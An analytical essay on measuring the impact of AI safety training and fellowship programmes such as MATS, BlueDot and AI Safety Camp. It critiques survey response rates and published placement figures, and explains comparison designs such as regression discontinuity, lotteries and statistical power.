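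The first premise is about what the recruiter gives up. Coefficient Giving's advocate thinks many of the latest hires at organisations such as Redwood, METR and UK AISI could found or help lead a top field-building organisation, and would do more good that way than in their current jobs, but admits to having no rigorous way to compare the two. Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood, did not know how many of these people could do it, but thought those who could should strongly consider it. He also conceded that MATS had been at least competitive with Redwood as a way to get more safety research done, and that a rule of thumb against working on MATS in its early days would have been badly wrong. Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood's chief scientist, thinks the choice is less stark because research and field-building help each other. Someone who is good at research is often the best person to interest others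 in it, and could do so for a few hours a week.

The surveys bear mainly on the second premise, that it is possible to change talented people's careers. Coefficient Giving concludes from them that fairly simple programmes do this reliably. That goes too far, because the surveys left out people whom a programme reached without changing their plans. But the surveys are decent evidence that programmes sometimes matter a great deal. If careers were mostly a matter of chance or family, it would be odd for 60% of respondents to name a funded programme unprompted, even in a friendly sample.

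The friend must also be someone who would not otherwise have joined. Hazell, for example, credits a career grant and a governance fellowship with getting him into useful work much faster, but says he would probably have ended up in AI governance anyway. For people like him, *L* should be the time saved, perhaps a year or two, rather than a whole career.

Critics in the online discussion of the argument focused on how much recruits would achieve. One guessed that perhaps half of those who start on AI safety in the next year will never catch up with AI systems in research ability, and said they would already put less effort into reaching beginners. Another replied that very little of the field's impact comes from research and most comes from helping people understand the situation. Coefficient Giving's advocate added that many people, even university students, have gone from first interest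 to useful work in under a year, but accepted that short timelines weaken the case for reaching school pupils. These examples are again success stories. They show that some people become useful in time, but don't answer the objection about the half who may not.

Recruits also give up the work they would otherwise have done. One critic asked why someone with years of experience in public health or feeding the homeless should move to AI safety, and described meeting dozens of people who seemed pressured to do so whatever their background. Supporters replied that the field needs managers, recruiters and policy staff as well as researchers, and one knew two doctors from public health who now do exceptional work on AI risk. Both sides may be right about the people they know. The formula above counts only the recruiter's lost year, so it overstates the value of recruiting whenever the recruit's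 old job did a lot of good. It also assumes that recruits help, but some will go on to make AI more capable.

One argument in the discussion would strengthen the case. If Anthropic's wealthy staff and investors soon give large sums to AI safety, money will be easier to find and good people to spend it on will be scarcer. Setting up a programme and training people takes time, so it would make sense to start before the money arrives.

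### Asking graduates

Surveys of graduates begin with everyone who finished a programme, so in principle they can count people who left the field. The best-known is the MATS alumni survey published in 2024. Among the 46% of alumni who replied, 78% were working on alignment, some as independent researchers.

Of the respondents, 78% said that their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without MATS. Another question asked about speed, and 14% said MATS had sped up their publications by one to six months, while 10% said by more than six months. The share of publications that depended on MATS is probably lower than 78%, because "possibly" can mean a small chance. For example, if half of the 78% answered "possibly", meaning a 25% chance, and the other half "probably", meaning 75%, the expected share of publications that would not have happened is 39%. Some of these people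 would also have written a different paper without MATS.

MATS followed up in more detail with 36 scholars who had stayed on for a four-month extension in 2024. Mentors and outside reviewers had chosen them from 50 applicants, so they were probably stronger than the average fellow. About five months after the extension ended, 18 of them replied. Of these, 61% were working full-time on AI safety, 22% were doing some safety-related work and 17% (three people) had no job. A third were doing independent research, although almost all the scholars had hoped to join an existing safety organisation. Nobody who had planned to join a leading AI company had clearly succeeded, although one person took a non-safety technical job at such a company.

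MATS deserves credit for publishing this and for calling the unemployment a partial failure of its own support for leavers. A phrase like "working in AI safety" can cover both a permanent researcher at UK AISI and someone living on a six-month grant while applying for jobs, although the second may leave the field when the money runs out.

MATS has said it is preparing a new impact analysis. The closest substitute so far is an unsigned page about MATS and its selection process, which summarises an alumni survey from the third quarter of 2025. The survey had 123 respondents, probably fewer than a third of all alumni. The page says that engaged and successful alumni were more likely to reply, and it treats the results as an upper bound. For the latest cohort covered, it lists 94% of respondents as working at an AI safety organisation and 100% at a frontier lab, so either the two categories overlap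 almost completely or one of the figures is wrong. The text also says that alumni credited better skills less often than connections or a stronger CV, but skills come first in the page's own table, with 32 mentions. These problems make the survey figures unsuitable for updating the 2024 results.

### What the missing replies could hide

If only 46% of alumni replied to a survey and 78% of those were working on alignment, the true rate among all alumni could be anywhere from about 36% to 90%. Out of every 100 alumni, 46 replied, and about 36 of them were working on alignment. The true rate is about 36% if none of the other 54 were, and about 90% if all of them were.

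If a fraction *r* of graduates reply and a fraction *p* of those have the outcome, the true rate lies between *rp* and *rp* + (1 − *r*). The gap between these limits is 1 − *r*, the share who did not reply. With 46% replying, the gap is 54 percentage points, however many people were surveyed. The 2020 survey of people in the field had a 90% response rate, so its gap is 10 points. That survey's weakness is in whom it invited, and a high response rate does not correct for that.

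AI Safety Camp puts newcomers into small teams to work on a research project for a few weeks under a mentor. Holton and Yagudin surveyed its past participants for an assessment that the camp's organisers commissioned, and got 24 replies from 249 people. Four respondents said the camp had been pivotal in getting them to start alignment research.

| Survey and result | Replies | Rate among those who replied | Lowest possible rate | Highest possible rate |
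|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATS alumni (2024), working on alignment | 46% | 78% | 36% | 90% |
| MATS extension (2024), full-time on AI safety | 18 of 36 | 61% | 31% | 81% |
| AI Safety Camp, camp was pivotal | 24 of 249 | 17% | 2% | 92% |

The extremes are unlikely. It is very unlikely that every MATS graduate who didn't reply to the survey has left the field, and no one believes the camp was pivotal for 92% of its participants. If instead the MATS graduates who didn't reply work on alignment at half the rate of those who did, the true MATS figure is 57%. It falls below 50% only if fewer than about 26% of nonrespondents work on alignment.

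People who left the field have less reason to answer a survey from an organisation they have lost touch with, so the true rate is probably below 78%. It could also be higher, if the busiest and most successful alumni were the ones who didn't reply. The easiest way to find out would be to follow up with 20 randomly chosen non-respondents.

### Looking people up

Researchers can also avoid this problem by looking up people's careers online, which doesn't depend on their replying. Holton and Yagudin did this for 101 participants in three of the earlier camps, all held online. They found that 21 had first published on AI safety after the camp, not counting work from the camp project itself. They then removed those with earlier research experience in AI or related fields, who might have moved into safety anyway. That left eight people, or 7.9%, who had plausibly changed course because of the camp.

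The 7.9% estimate is less than half the survey's 17%, but much higher than the 1.6% that would result if the camp had been pivotal for none of the people who didn't reply. Holton had expected to find virtually no real changes of direction, but found several clear ones. The method misses people who went into policy or operations and never published, and the choice of the eight was a matter of judgement. Both directors of the firm that did the assessment are former participants, though Holton's investigation was independent. Still, 7.9% is a far better estimate than either of the others, and anyone with a list of names could produce a similar estimate for another programme.

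Chris Clay made the widest attempt of this kind. *Where do AI safety fellows go* covers 647 people from nine fellowships, including 218 from MATS, 118 from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) and 84 from ERA, a fellowship in Cambridge. The post probably dates from the winter of 2025–26, and Thomas-Walters's audit must be mistaken in dating it to January 2024. Clay thought that the profiles covered between a third and a half of all alumni, which would imply at least 436 from MATS, and *Apply to MATS Summer 2026* gives the MATS total as 446. A reader's comment beneath Clay's post also quotes the 446.

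About 80% of the alumni still worked in AI safety. Clay calls the figure a rough indication because he produced it quickly, using AI tools to extract the data and his own judgement to decide which jobs counted. The figure matches MATS's claim about its own alumni but only weakly confirms it, since MATS supplied a third of the profiles.

Clay could find only people who mention their fellowship on LinkedIn. Someone who has gone back to ordinary software engineering may drop the fellowship from their profile, which would push the 80% up. A reader pointed out that senior people in the field might also remove it, to avoid unwanted messages, which would push the figure down. If the profiles cover half of all alumni, and 80% of those are in the field, the true rate could be anywhere from 40% to 90%. If they cover a third, the range is 27% to 93%. So Clay's dataset, though much bigger than the MATS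 survey, does not put tighter limits on the true rate.

The data on repeat fellowships are more reliable because they come directly from the profiles. In all, 139 people (21.5%) had done at least one other fellowship, about 12% before and 11% after. ERA seems to act as a feeder, with 20% of its fellows going on to another fellowship, compared with 7% at MATS.

Clay thought it somewhat inefficient for people to do more than one fellowship, since all nine programmes are supposed to lead more or less directly to jobs. Kidd compared it to students doing several internships before they graduate, and said that about 10% of each MATS cohort had done MATS before. Each could be right about different people, since someone who needs six months to change careers may need two fellowships. But another reader suspected that some fellows come back mainly for the money, in which case a research grant might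 serve them better and free a mentor for somebody new.

Some of the 647 people did more than one fellowship. Together they took up at least 786 places, so adding up graduates across programmes could count at least 139 of them twice.

### BlueDot's 2022 course

BlueDot's 2022 course on AI alignment is the most useful case, because its organisers knew before it started what people were doing and wanted to do. It had 450 applicants and offered places to 342, at a cost of £440 per student. From CVs, LinkedIn profiles and application forms, the team judged that 18 of the 342 (5%) were already working on AI safety. In early 2024 it searched for the same people online and sent them a survey. By then 123 (36%) were working on AI safety more or less full-time.

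That is an increase of 105 people, or 31 percentage points. If the course caused all of it, that would be a surprisingly large effect for a part-time course.

On their application forms, 85 of the 105 had already said that they wanted to work in AI safety and had tentative plans for getting there. The other 20 had either intended to do something else or made no career plans. If the course is credited only with those 20, it raised the share of people in the field by 6 percentage points, and the cost per additional person rises from about £1,400 to about £7,500.

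Both figures come from the same 342 people. The gap between them depends entirely on what would have happened to the 85 without the course, and BlueDot has no comparison group to show this. BlueDot accepted three-quarters of applicants, so its selection probably explains little of the result, but the applicants had selected themselves by signing up for a course on alignment. The field was also growing quickly, which would have created openings for many of them even if they hadn't taken the course.

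The gain could also be less than six points, because BlueDot believes that most of the 20, not all of them, would otherwise be outside the field. If the true number is 15, the gain is 4 points. But some of the 85 may be in the field because of the course, despite their earlier plans. People applying for a course on AI safety have an obvious reason to say they want to work in AI safety, and plenty of people who plan a career change never make it. It would help to know how many of all 342 had expressed the same ambition, since 85 successes would be an exceptional rate of follow-through if 100 had and unremarkable if 300 had.

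BlueDot argues that the course helped the 85 find good roles sooner and do better work in them. This is plausible, and the replies to its survey support it, but BlueDot doesn't estimate how much time the course saved them. If each of the 20 adds five years of work to the field, they add 100 years in total. Speeding up the 85 by six months each would add about 42 more, which is substantial. To add as much as the 20 new careers, the course would have to have sped up each of the 85 by about 14 months.

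In 2022, BlueDot often didn't know who attended each session and had no idea whether participants were doing the reading. Some of the 123 may have dropped out after a week. If so, they are still counted as graduates, and the team could not have removed them from the total. BlueDot now tracks attendance and reading, so it could check whether people in later cohorts who finish the course do better than those who drop out. That comparison would have its own selection effect, because the keenest people are the most likely to finish.

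Coefficient Giving's 2023 survey of people already in the field offers a partial check. Only five of its 329 respondents listed the online version of this course among their top four influences. The survey came too early to catch many of the 2022 students, and it also covered people working on other risks. Even so, a course that had transformed a third of its students' careers should probably have come up more often. This may partly be because student groups taught the same material. Adam Kaufman, now at Redwood, joined a reading group at Harvard that used BlueDot's curriculum, made most of his close friends there, and later went through MATS. In a survey like this one, he might well have credited the university group and left out the curriculum.

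## What programmes publish and who checks it

Outsiders can argue over BlueDot's 2022 course only because BlueDot published its data and method. Most programmes publish much less, and Thomas-Walters's audit of 17 training programmes is the best source on how much less.

The 17 included research fellowships such as MATS, courses such as BlueDot's, AI Safety Camp and a fellowship that Anthropic runs. Thomas-Walters used AI tools to search for each programme's claims about its results before checking them by hand. She counted how many programmes had published each of five things:

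| What an evaluator would want to see | Programmes out of 17 |
|---|---|
| A comparison group of any kind | 0 |
| Outcome measures fixed before a cohort began | 0 |
| A full cost per outcome, including staff and overheads | 1 |
| A response rate for the survey behind the results | 2 |
| Caveats beside the headline figure | 2 |

The counts add up to five, so at least 12 of the 17 programmes publish none of these things.

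Checking by hand guards against figures that an AI tool misread or made up, but it doesn't reveal documents the tool never found. If the tool missed a programme's report, the programme would look as though it had published nothing. The two zeros are the results most exposed to this error. Still, Kidd replied to the audit at length and did not point to a comparison group that it had overlooked.

The count of zero outcome measures depends on how "measure" is defined. ARENA, which teaches machine learning skills for safety work, judged its early 2026 cohort against four success criteria: finding good participants, teaching them, connecting them with the field and speeding up their move into it. Even if ARENA chose these before the cohort began, they are goals rather than measures. A measure would specify a result that ARENA could clearly have missed, such as 15 of the 29 participants being in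 full-time safety jobs within six months. ARENA called the cohort extremely successful, and the first figure it gave in support was an average enjoyment rating of 9.7 out of 10.

Response rates are much easier to fix. A 2022 summer course got survey replies from 100% of its graduates, according to *ML Safety Scholars Summer 2022 Retrospective*. The survey was anonymous, but students had to confirm they had filled it in before receiving their stipend. This only works while the programme still owes people money, and it misses those who dropped out. But a fellowship with a large stipend could hold back a few hundred dollars until its fellows answer a follow-up survey a year later.

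### Where the best figures appear

Thomas-Walters noticed that the most impressive figures tended to appear in the least detailed documents. LASR Labs, a research programme in London, states only in recruitment posts that 90% of its alumni have gone on to work in AI safety or security. The Talos Fellowship, which trains people for AI policy work, gives its 70% figure only in an appeal for donations. Neither has published an impact report, whereas MATS and ARENA have, and their figures are lower. LASR's fellows may do better, but nobody outside LASR can tell whether they do.

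Some organisations also gave different figures for the same result on different pages. Thomas-Walters suspected nothing worse than old pages that nobody had updated.

A detailed report gives its publisher specific claims to correct and readers specific claims to dispute, which a bare figure of 90% does not. The *MATS alumni impact analysis* originally listed five alumni as working on AI capabilities, meaning making models more powerful. MATS later cut this to three because two of the five had not finished the programme in the period the report covered. It also disclosed that two of the remaining three had replied too late to appear in its statistics. The category was hard to apply, since one of the three described their job as "alignment and pretraining at Anthropic" and another was helping start-ups that aim to improve AI safety.

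The audit also has minor errors, none of which changes the five counts. For example, it puts a MATS cohort at 60 people, while the unsigned analysis of MATS's selection process gives about 120.

### Do richer programmes publish less?

Thomas-Walters also concluded that rigour "appears to run inversely to funding". Her main evidence is a comparison of AI Safety Camp with BlueDot. AI Safety Camp runs on $60,000 to $300,000 a year and has never had a grant from a major funder, yet it is the only one of the 17 programmes to have commissioned an outside assessment and published it in full (Holton and Yagudin, 2024, *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp (Arb Research)*). BlueDot has raised $35 million and advertises that 25% of its graduates "land impactful roles within six months", but it doesn't define an impactful role, give the number of graduates or explain how it arrived at the figure.

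Kidd replied that he believed that the camp had commissioned the assessment because its fundraising had largely failed, and that programmes with willing funders had no strong reason to do the same. He also pointed out that MATS, the best-funded programme, publishes a lot of data.

The second reply is good, since Thomas-Walters herself called MATS one of the most transparent programmes in the audit. Two programmes, a poorly funded one with an outside assessment and a well-funded one with a vague percentage, are too few to show a trend. Comparing all 17 programmes' budgets with their scores on the five items would be a better test, but at least 12 programmes scored zero, so it probably wouldn't show much either.

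Kidd's first reply explains the pattern but doesn't make it more reassuring. If he is right, programmes produce evidence when they are short of money and have little reason to once they are well funded. That would mean the big funders are not insisting on *public* evidence.

BlueDot Impact's *2022 AI Alignment Course Impact* gives the denominator, starting point and method that the 25% claim lacks. The course cost about £150,000 in all. The audit's criticism of the 25% claim is therefore fair, but it doesn't apply to everything BlueDot has published, and BlueDot has evidently known for years how to report its results better.

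An outside assessment isn't necessarily independent. The camp's organisers, and two directors of the assessing firm who had attended the camp, could comment on the draft before publication. Holton and Yagudin disclosed this, and it is normal to let people correct errors about themselves, but a funder with no ties to the camp could reasonably have wanted a different assessor.

### Evaluations that outsiders can't read

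Kidd also argued that the audit had missed the most serious evaluation in the field. He said Coefficient Giving has investigated MATS's impact several times in great detail and has never published the results. He expected it had done the same for its other large grantees. The audit measured what programmes publish. If Kidd is right, their main funder may know much more about their impact.

One critic objected that Coefficient Giving is a grantmaker, not an impact evaluator. A grantmaker looks for the most promising of the available grants, and it could choose well without finding out what MATS's fellows would have done without the programme. The critic compared Coefficient Giving with GiveWell, which recommends global health charities. GiveWell assesses whether to fund the distribution of oral rehydration salts, but relies on specialists to measure its effects. Coefficient Giving has no such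 specialists in AI safety, so it lacks comparable measurements unless it has privately followed up rejected applicants.

The other objection is that nobody can check unpublished work. Readers have to trust the word of someone whose organisation received the money that the investigations were detailed and the results were good. Another commenter said publication would let applicants choose between programmes, programmes learn from one another, other donors use the findings, and outsiders improve the method.

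Secrecy can be justified. The same commenter accepted that a funder might corrupt its own process by revealing how it makes decisions, presumably because applicants would tailor their work to its scoring criteria. A serious evaluation of a fellowship would probably also contain frank judgements of named people. Open Philanthropy had good reason to keep private the values it assigned to individual careers in its 2020 survey.

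Neither reason justifies withholding everything. Coefficient Giving could publish how many fellows it traced, which jobs it counted and what it concluded, without naming the fellows. A commenter who had tried a very brief version of the exercise for Manifund asked only for the rough calculations behind grants of more than $10 million. Those calculations presumably exist already.

Kidd later clarified that a capable independent team would obviously be better than a funder's own staff. But he worried that such a team would need to understand AI safety strategy, and that grantmakers already struggle to hire people who do. An evaluator without that background might choose a misleading proxy. He would like to see a "GiveWell for AI safety", and said he would fund one if he didn't have a conflict of interest.

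A critic replied that evaluation is a skill too, and that very few people in AI safety have trained in it. Judging whether a fellow's research matters takes technical knowledge, but counting how many fellows have jobs does not. Thomas-Walters carried out the audit despite being new to the field. Programmes can therefore reasonably cite the shortage of experts for having no verdict on their impact, but not for leaving out a response rate.

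One commenter argued that the programmes plainly work, so the money for this effort would be better spent on a talented manager with a short-term performance target. Somebody would still have to choose that target, and a manager whose pay depended on placements could raise them by admitting people who were about to get jobs anyway.

### Steps towards better reporting

ML4Good, which runs eight-day residential training camps, was not among the 17, but it responded to the audit by publishing an impact assessment. According to ML4Good, the assessment includes a response rate, an attempt to allow for the people who didn't reply, a full cost per outcome and a list of caveats. ML4Good fixed its outcome measures before it surveyed its alumni, though not before it ran the camps. It has no comparison group yet but aims to have one for its next cohort.

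ML4Good had already used the assessment in a funding application, so it only needed publishing. Other programmes probably have similar documents.

A programme's cost per outcome depends on how many of the outcomes would not have happened without it. ML4Good has put the average cost of a camp at about €30,000, or €2,000 for each of 15 participants. If three of the 15 change career because of the camp, each change costs €10,000. If only one person in every two camps does, each change costs €60,000.

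Shared standards would make such figures comparable, and Coefficient Giving was "considering an internal project to help set and share clearer standards" when it published *Reflecting on our Recent Effective Careers RFP* (2026). The report covers a call for proposals from organisations that help people into high-impact careers. The call drew 474 applications, and 28 organisations won about $13 million in total. The team found that applicants monitored their results in widely differing ways.

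This statement predates the audit, which quotes it. *Reflecting on our Recent Effective Giving RFP* (Basnak, 2025) used almost the same words 14 months before the statement, about groups that raise money for charities. Both come from the effective giving and careers team. A different team funds most of the AI safety programmes, and the standard wouldn't bind its grantees unless that team adopted it.

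The careers team has a use for one. It judged many career programmes by how many career changes they could produce for their budget, which is fair only if they all count career changes in the same way. The team also has money for this, since Coefficient Giving's *Going Bigger* (2026) lists better evaluation of impact among the team's four areas of grantmaking. One of its new grants will help measure the long-term effects of the ODI Fellowship, which places young economists in the governments of poorer countries. A similar grant could help measure the long-term effects of an AI safety fellowship.

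### Kairos and its database

Kairos supports university groups and runs SPAR, a large research training programme. In 2026 it announced that Coefficient Giving had given it $50 million for two years. In what it called a "shallow retrospective", Kairos had identified around 80 people who took full-time jobs at core AI safety organisations after taking part in its programmes.

Kairos went through all its past records and had an AI agent search for people now working full-time in the field. Its staff then checked each one, including whether the employer met a fairly high bar for taking AI risk seriously. Thomas-Walters's audit worked in much the same way, but programmes look worse in it if documents were missed. Kairos can fairly call its count of 80 conservative, because missing people would only make it too low.

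Kairos's count of 80 careers could overstate its impact. Kairos believes that a large fraction of them are mainly due to its efforts, partly because many of these people had been through no other organisation's programmes. No other programme can also count those people, but they might have found another course if Kairos had not existed. The announcement also omits the total number of participants. SPAR alone expects to accept well over 500 people in its current round. The 80 would be 8% of participants if 1,000 people had passed through all of Kairos's programmes, and 4% if 2,000 had.

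Kairos also estimates that its most promising participants start having an impact within about 5 to 9 months, but this figure is harder to interpret. It used to expect one to three years, and the change is one reason it is putting more into university groups. The estimate covers roughly the top 10% of people in SPAR and the top 30% in its programme for group organisers, though Kairos admits it is hard to be precise about who is included. The estimate is partly circular if moving quickly into a job helps someone to look promising.

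Thomas-Walters wrote that Kairos had raised the $50 million "on" this retrospective. That may be unfair, as Coefficient Giving could have relied on its own private work. But Kairos thanks Coefficient Giving's capacity-building team for "substantially shaping" its new strategy, so if that team later evaluated Kairos, it would partly be evaluating its own ideas.

The grant makes a public target more important. The $50 million spread over 500 new careers, more than six times the number in the retrospective, comes to $100,000 per career. Some of the money will fund work that doesn't show up as placements, such as an incubator for new organisations. A reader of the Kairos announcement worried that Kairos was starting too many projects at once and overestimating how clear each project's criteria for success were. Kairos could address that concern by publishing the criteria now.

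Its most useful contribution to evaluation may be Talent Commons, a database of programme participants and job applicants that it is testing with several American organisations. The database is mainly for recruitment. The director of one field-building organisation had sketched a similar tool in *Someone needs to fix talent in AI Safety, Please*. Weronika Żurek, in *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, suggested a shared database of promising candidates whom programmes had rejected, and noted that many application forms already ask for permission to share data.

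Kairos hopes the database will later help track programmes' impact. If it covered rejected applicants as well as participants, it could supply the comparison groups that the audit looked for. People can opt out, and should be able to, so it could have the same gaps as an alumni survey. Others would also be judging Kairos by records that Kairos itself keeps, which is a good reason to give outside researchers access.

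### What to ask of a placement figure

Nobody has to wait for a database or a shared standard. Anyone who reads that a certain percentage of a programme's graduates work in AI safety can already ask for:

- The two numbers behind the percentage. Talos's 70% is 58 people out of 83, which is more than most programmes offer.
- How many graduates did not reply or could not be found, so that the reader can work out the lowest possible rate.
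- How many people started the programme and dropped out, and whether the figure includes them.
- How long after the programme the count took place.
- Which jobs qualify, and whether short grants and further fellowships count.
- How many graduates now work on making AI more capable.
- How many were already working in the field when they applied.
- Who decided which jobs qualified, and whether they did so before seeing the results.
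- The full cost, including salaries and overheads.
- What happened to the applicants who just missed a place, or a plain statement that the programme has never looked.

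## Comparing accepted applicants with rejected ones

Fellowships reject most applicants. Following up with them is the obvious way to estimate what the fellows would have done without the fellowship, but none of the 17 programmes in Thomas-Walters's audit had published an attempt to do this. Nobody appears to have published a randomised study of AI safety training either.

Jamie Bernardi, who used to run BlueDot's AI safety courses, wrote in 2024 that people running a course can never know what its participants would have done without it, because people take it when they are already interested in the topic. Comparing them with rejected applicants partly solves this, since those applicants were also interested enough to apply. But the two groups still differ, because the selectors thought the rejected applicants were weaker.

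### Near misses

Suppose a fellowship has 2,000 applicants for 200 places. No AI safety fellowship admits that many at once, but round numbers make the example easier to follow. The selectors score everyone, and the top 200 all accept a place. The outcome is whether a person works full-time on AI safety 18 months after the decision. Thomas-Walters proposed this as the main measure because outsiders can usually find it on LinkedIn.

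Suppose also that an applicant at the cutoff would have a 60% chance of such a job without the fellowship. That chance rises by one percentage point for every ten places up the ranking, and falls at the same rate below the cutoff until it reaches zero. The fellowship raises the chance by 10 points for everyone who attends. An evaluator would know none of this, but would see that 160 of the 200 fellows (80%) and 180 of the 1,800 rejected applicants (10%) work in the field, a gap of 70 points.

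A near-miss comparison uses only the people closest to the cutoff. Of the 100 lowest-ranked fellows, 75 work in the field, compared with 55 of the 100 highest-ranked rejected applicants. The gap is now 20 points, but half of it is still a selection effect, because these fellows rank 100 places higher on average than these rejected applicants. Using only 20 people on each side would shrink the selection effect to 2 points, but one person would then shift a group's rate by 5 points, so chance could easily hide the fellowship's effect.

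The comparison assumes that applicants on either side of the cutoff are alike in everything that affects their careers, apart from the fellowship. An evaluator can partly check this by comparing their earlier publications, degrees and work experience.

The evaluator also has to trace both groups equally well. Suppose the fellowship has no effect and 70% of each group work in the field, but an online search finds 95% of the fellows and only 80% of the near misses. If the evaluator assumes that everyone the search missed has left the field, the measured rates are about 67% for fellows and 56% for near misses, which makes the fellowship look effective.

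### The jump at the cutoff

A regression discontinuity uses the scores to remove the rest of the selection effect. The evaluator plots outcomes against scores, fits one line through the fellows and another through the rejected applicants, and compares the two lines at the cutoff. In the example, the fellows' line falls to 70% at the cutoff and the rejected applicants' line rises to 60%, so the fellowship's true effect is 10 percentage points.

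Comparing applicants just above and just below the cutoff works if, without the fellowship, their outcomes would have changed smoothly with score across the cutoff, and if the evaluator has fitted the right shape of line to those outcomes. It fails if selectors raise the scores of applicants they favour to get them over the cutoff. Evaluators can check for this by counting the applicants at each score. Unusually few just below the cutoff and unusually many just above it would suggest that someone had adjusted the scores.

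In practice, some people decline their places and others get in from the waiting list, so crossing the cutoff might raise the chance of attending by 80 percentage points instead of 100. The 10-point effect would then show up as a jump of 8 points, and the evaluator would divide 8 by 0.8 to recover the 10. Statisticians call this a fuzzy discontinuity. The estimate also assumes that crossing the cutoff affects people's careers only through attendance. That assumption would fail if someone declined the place but listing the offer on their CV still helped their career.

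### Drawing lots

The selectors could guarantee places to the top 100 applicants, reject everyone ranked below 300th, and award the other 100 places by lottery among the 200 in between. Only chance separates the winners from the losers, so without the fellowship both groups would have had the same average chance of working in the field, 60% in this example. With the fellowship, 70 of the 100 winners work in the field, compared with 60 of the 100 losers.

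This design needs no fitted line and no assumption about how good the selectors are. The evaluator must compare all winners with all losers, including winners who turned the place down. Leaving those people out would bring back a selection effect, because the winners who accept may be keener.

All three designs estimate the effect on people near the cutoff. The lottery cannot measure the effect on the 100 strongest applicants, who were never at risk of rejection.

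### How many people a study needs

The figures in the example are averages, and the results in any single year would differ from them because of luck. A comparison of 100 lottery winners with 100 losers would have only about a one-in-three chance of detecting the 10-point effect.

That chance is called the study's power. Researchers usually aim for 80% power and a 5% significance level, which means that a fellowship with no effect would still produce a "significant" result one time in 20. If the true rates in two equal groups are *a* and *b*, and *m* is halfway between them, the number of people needed in each group is about

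*n* = [1.96 √(2*m*(1 − *m*)) + 0.84 √(*a*(1 − *a*) + *b*(1 − *b*))]² ÷ (*a* − *b*)².

Telling 80% from 60% takes about 82 people per group. Halving the gap to 10 points raises the number to about 293, because the formula divides by the square of the gap.

| True rates | People per group in a lottery | People on each side of a discontinuity |
|---|---|---|
| 80% and 60% | 82 | about 330 |
| 80% and 70% | 293 | about 1,170 |
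| 80% and 75% | about 1,090 | about 4,400 |

A discontinuity design needs about four times as many people as a lottery, even in a simple case where applicants' scores are evenly spread and outcomes follow a straight line on each side of the cutoff. This is because the estimate depends on where each fitted line meets the cutoff, and a fitted line is much less certain at its end than in its middle. A plain near-miss comparison needs no more people than a lottery, but it doesn't remove all of the selection effect.

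Cohorts are small, with 12 to 16 people at LASR Labs, about 30 at ARENA and about 120 at MATS. If MATS filled 40 places in each cohort by lottery and followed 40 applicants who lost the draw, it would need three cohorts to detect a 20-point effect and eight to detect a 10-point effect. At three cohorts a year, running eight cohorts would take more than two and a half years, plus the 18-month wait for the last results. Even if LASR filled every place by lottery, it would need at least six cohorts to detect a 20-point effect.

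Thomas-Walters therefore suggests pooling programmes. Each would compare its fellows with its near misses, and an evaluator would average the differences. Ten programmes with 30 fellows and 30 near misses each would supply 300 people per group, enough to detect a 10-point gap in a simple comparison but far too few for a regression discontinuity design. The average might not describe any of the programmes, though, since five that add 20 points and five that add nothing would average 10. The programmes would also have to agree on what counts as an AI safety job, and somebody who was narrowly rejected by three of them would appear in the data three times.

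A study too small by these standards can still test a claim that a fellowship has a very large effect. Suppose 32 of 40 fellows and 28 of 40 near misses end up in the field. The gap is 10 points, with a 95% confidence interval from about −9 to +29. That wouldn't show whether the fellowship works, but it would be strong evidence against a claim that most of the fellows are in the field because of it.

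One commenter on the audit worried that readers would take a statistically insignificant result as proof that a programme had failed. Another replied that concluding this requires a separate test of whether any effect is too small to matter. Programmes could avoid much of the confusion by publishing the whole confidence interval.

### Grants for Dutch researchers

The best precedents come from research funding. *The Matthew effect in science funding* (Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt, 2018) studies a Dutch scheme that gives €250,000 grants to researchers who have recently finished their PhDs. The scheme suits a discontinuity design because every winner had a higher score than every loser. The paper compares the two applicants ranked just above each cutoff with the two just below.

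Among the narrow winners, 26% later won a larger mid-career grant, compared with 10% of the narrow losers. Over eight years, the winners received about €180,000 more in later funding, excluding the original grant. They were also more likely to be full professors by 2018 (28% against 19%). Applicants with neighbouring ranks elsewhere in the list did not differ significantly in later funding, so the gap at the cutoff probably did not reflect ability.

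Part of the gap arose because only 40% of losers applied for the mid-career grant, compared with 59% of winners. If losers had applied as often as winners and succeeded at the same rate as the losers who did apply, about 15% of them would have won the grant. On that rough calculation, discouragement or a lack of resources explains about 5 of the gap's 16 percentage points.

Winning did not noticeably increase the researchers' publications or citations. Bol and colleagues suggest that later reviewers may have been impressed by the first grant itself, or that it gave winners time to write better proposals. An AI safety fellowship could have a similar effect if employers treat it as a mark of quality and hire its graduates even though it hasn't made them better researchers. A study that measured only jobs would make the fellowship look like a complete success. Thomas-Walters proposes publications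 as a second measure, which would help, but not for people who go into policy.

### When rejection seems to help

*Early-career setback and future career impact* (Wang, Jones and Wang, 2019) applied the same idea to junior scientists who sought large grants from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). It compared 561 people who narrowly won with 623 who narrowly lost. Before the decision, the two groups looked alike on all ten characteristics it checked, including sex, experience and previous citations.

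A near miss raised the chance of disappearing from the NIH system over the next ten years by 12.6 percentage points. But among the applicants who stayed, 16.1% of the near misses' papers in the first five years were among the most cited 5% in their field, compared with 13.3% of the winners' papers.

The near misses may have done better because the weaker ones had dropped out. Wang and colleagues tested this by removing narrow winners with few highly cited papers until the two groups had equal dropout rates. The near misses still did better, so they concluded that the setback itself had probably improved some people's work.

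A later replication, *The Matthew effect and early-career setbacks in research funding*, casts doubt on this. It covers 109,624 applications to 14 programmes run by six funders. Near misses who reapplied five years later had more citations than narrow winners who reapplied, but the difference disappeared when the comparison included everyone, whether or not they reapplied. The most likely reason is that rejected scientists tend to reapply only if their work is going well. A simulation showed that this could produce the apparent benefit of rejection even after an adjustment like the one Wang and colleagues made. One of the replication's reviewers said the effect seemed to come from only one of the six funders.

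The same mistake would be easy to make with fellowships. Suppose ten fellows and ten near misses have the same range of ability. All ten fellows stay in AI safety, but the five weakest near misses leave. Anyone who compared the papers of those still in the field would conclude that the fellowship makes people worse researchers. A sound study has to follow everyone, including those who leave the field.

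The replication also shows that comparing only applicants near the cutoff can greatly shrink the apparent benefit of funding. Overall, 26% of applicants who had won early funding won funding later, compared with 15% of those who had not. Near the cutoff, the figures were 20% and 18%. Most of the programmes had no fixed cutoff because panels discussed the scores before deciding, so the researchers estimated one from the decisions. Evaluators could try the same with fellowships whose selectors don't follow the scores exactly.

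### A conference and its mailing list

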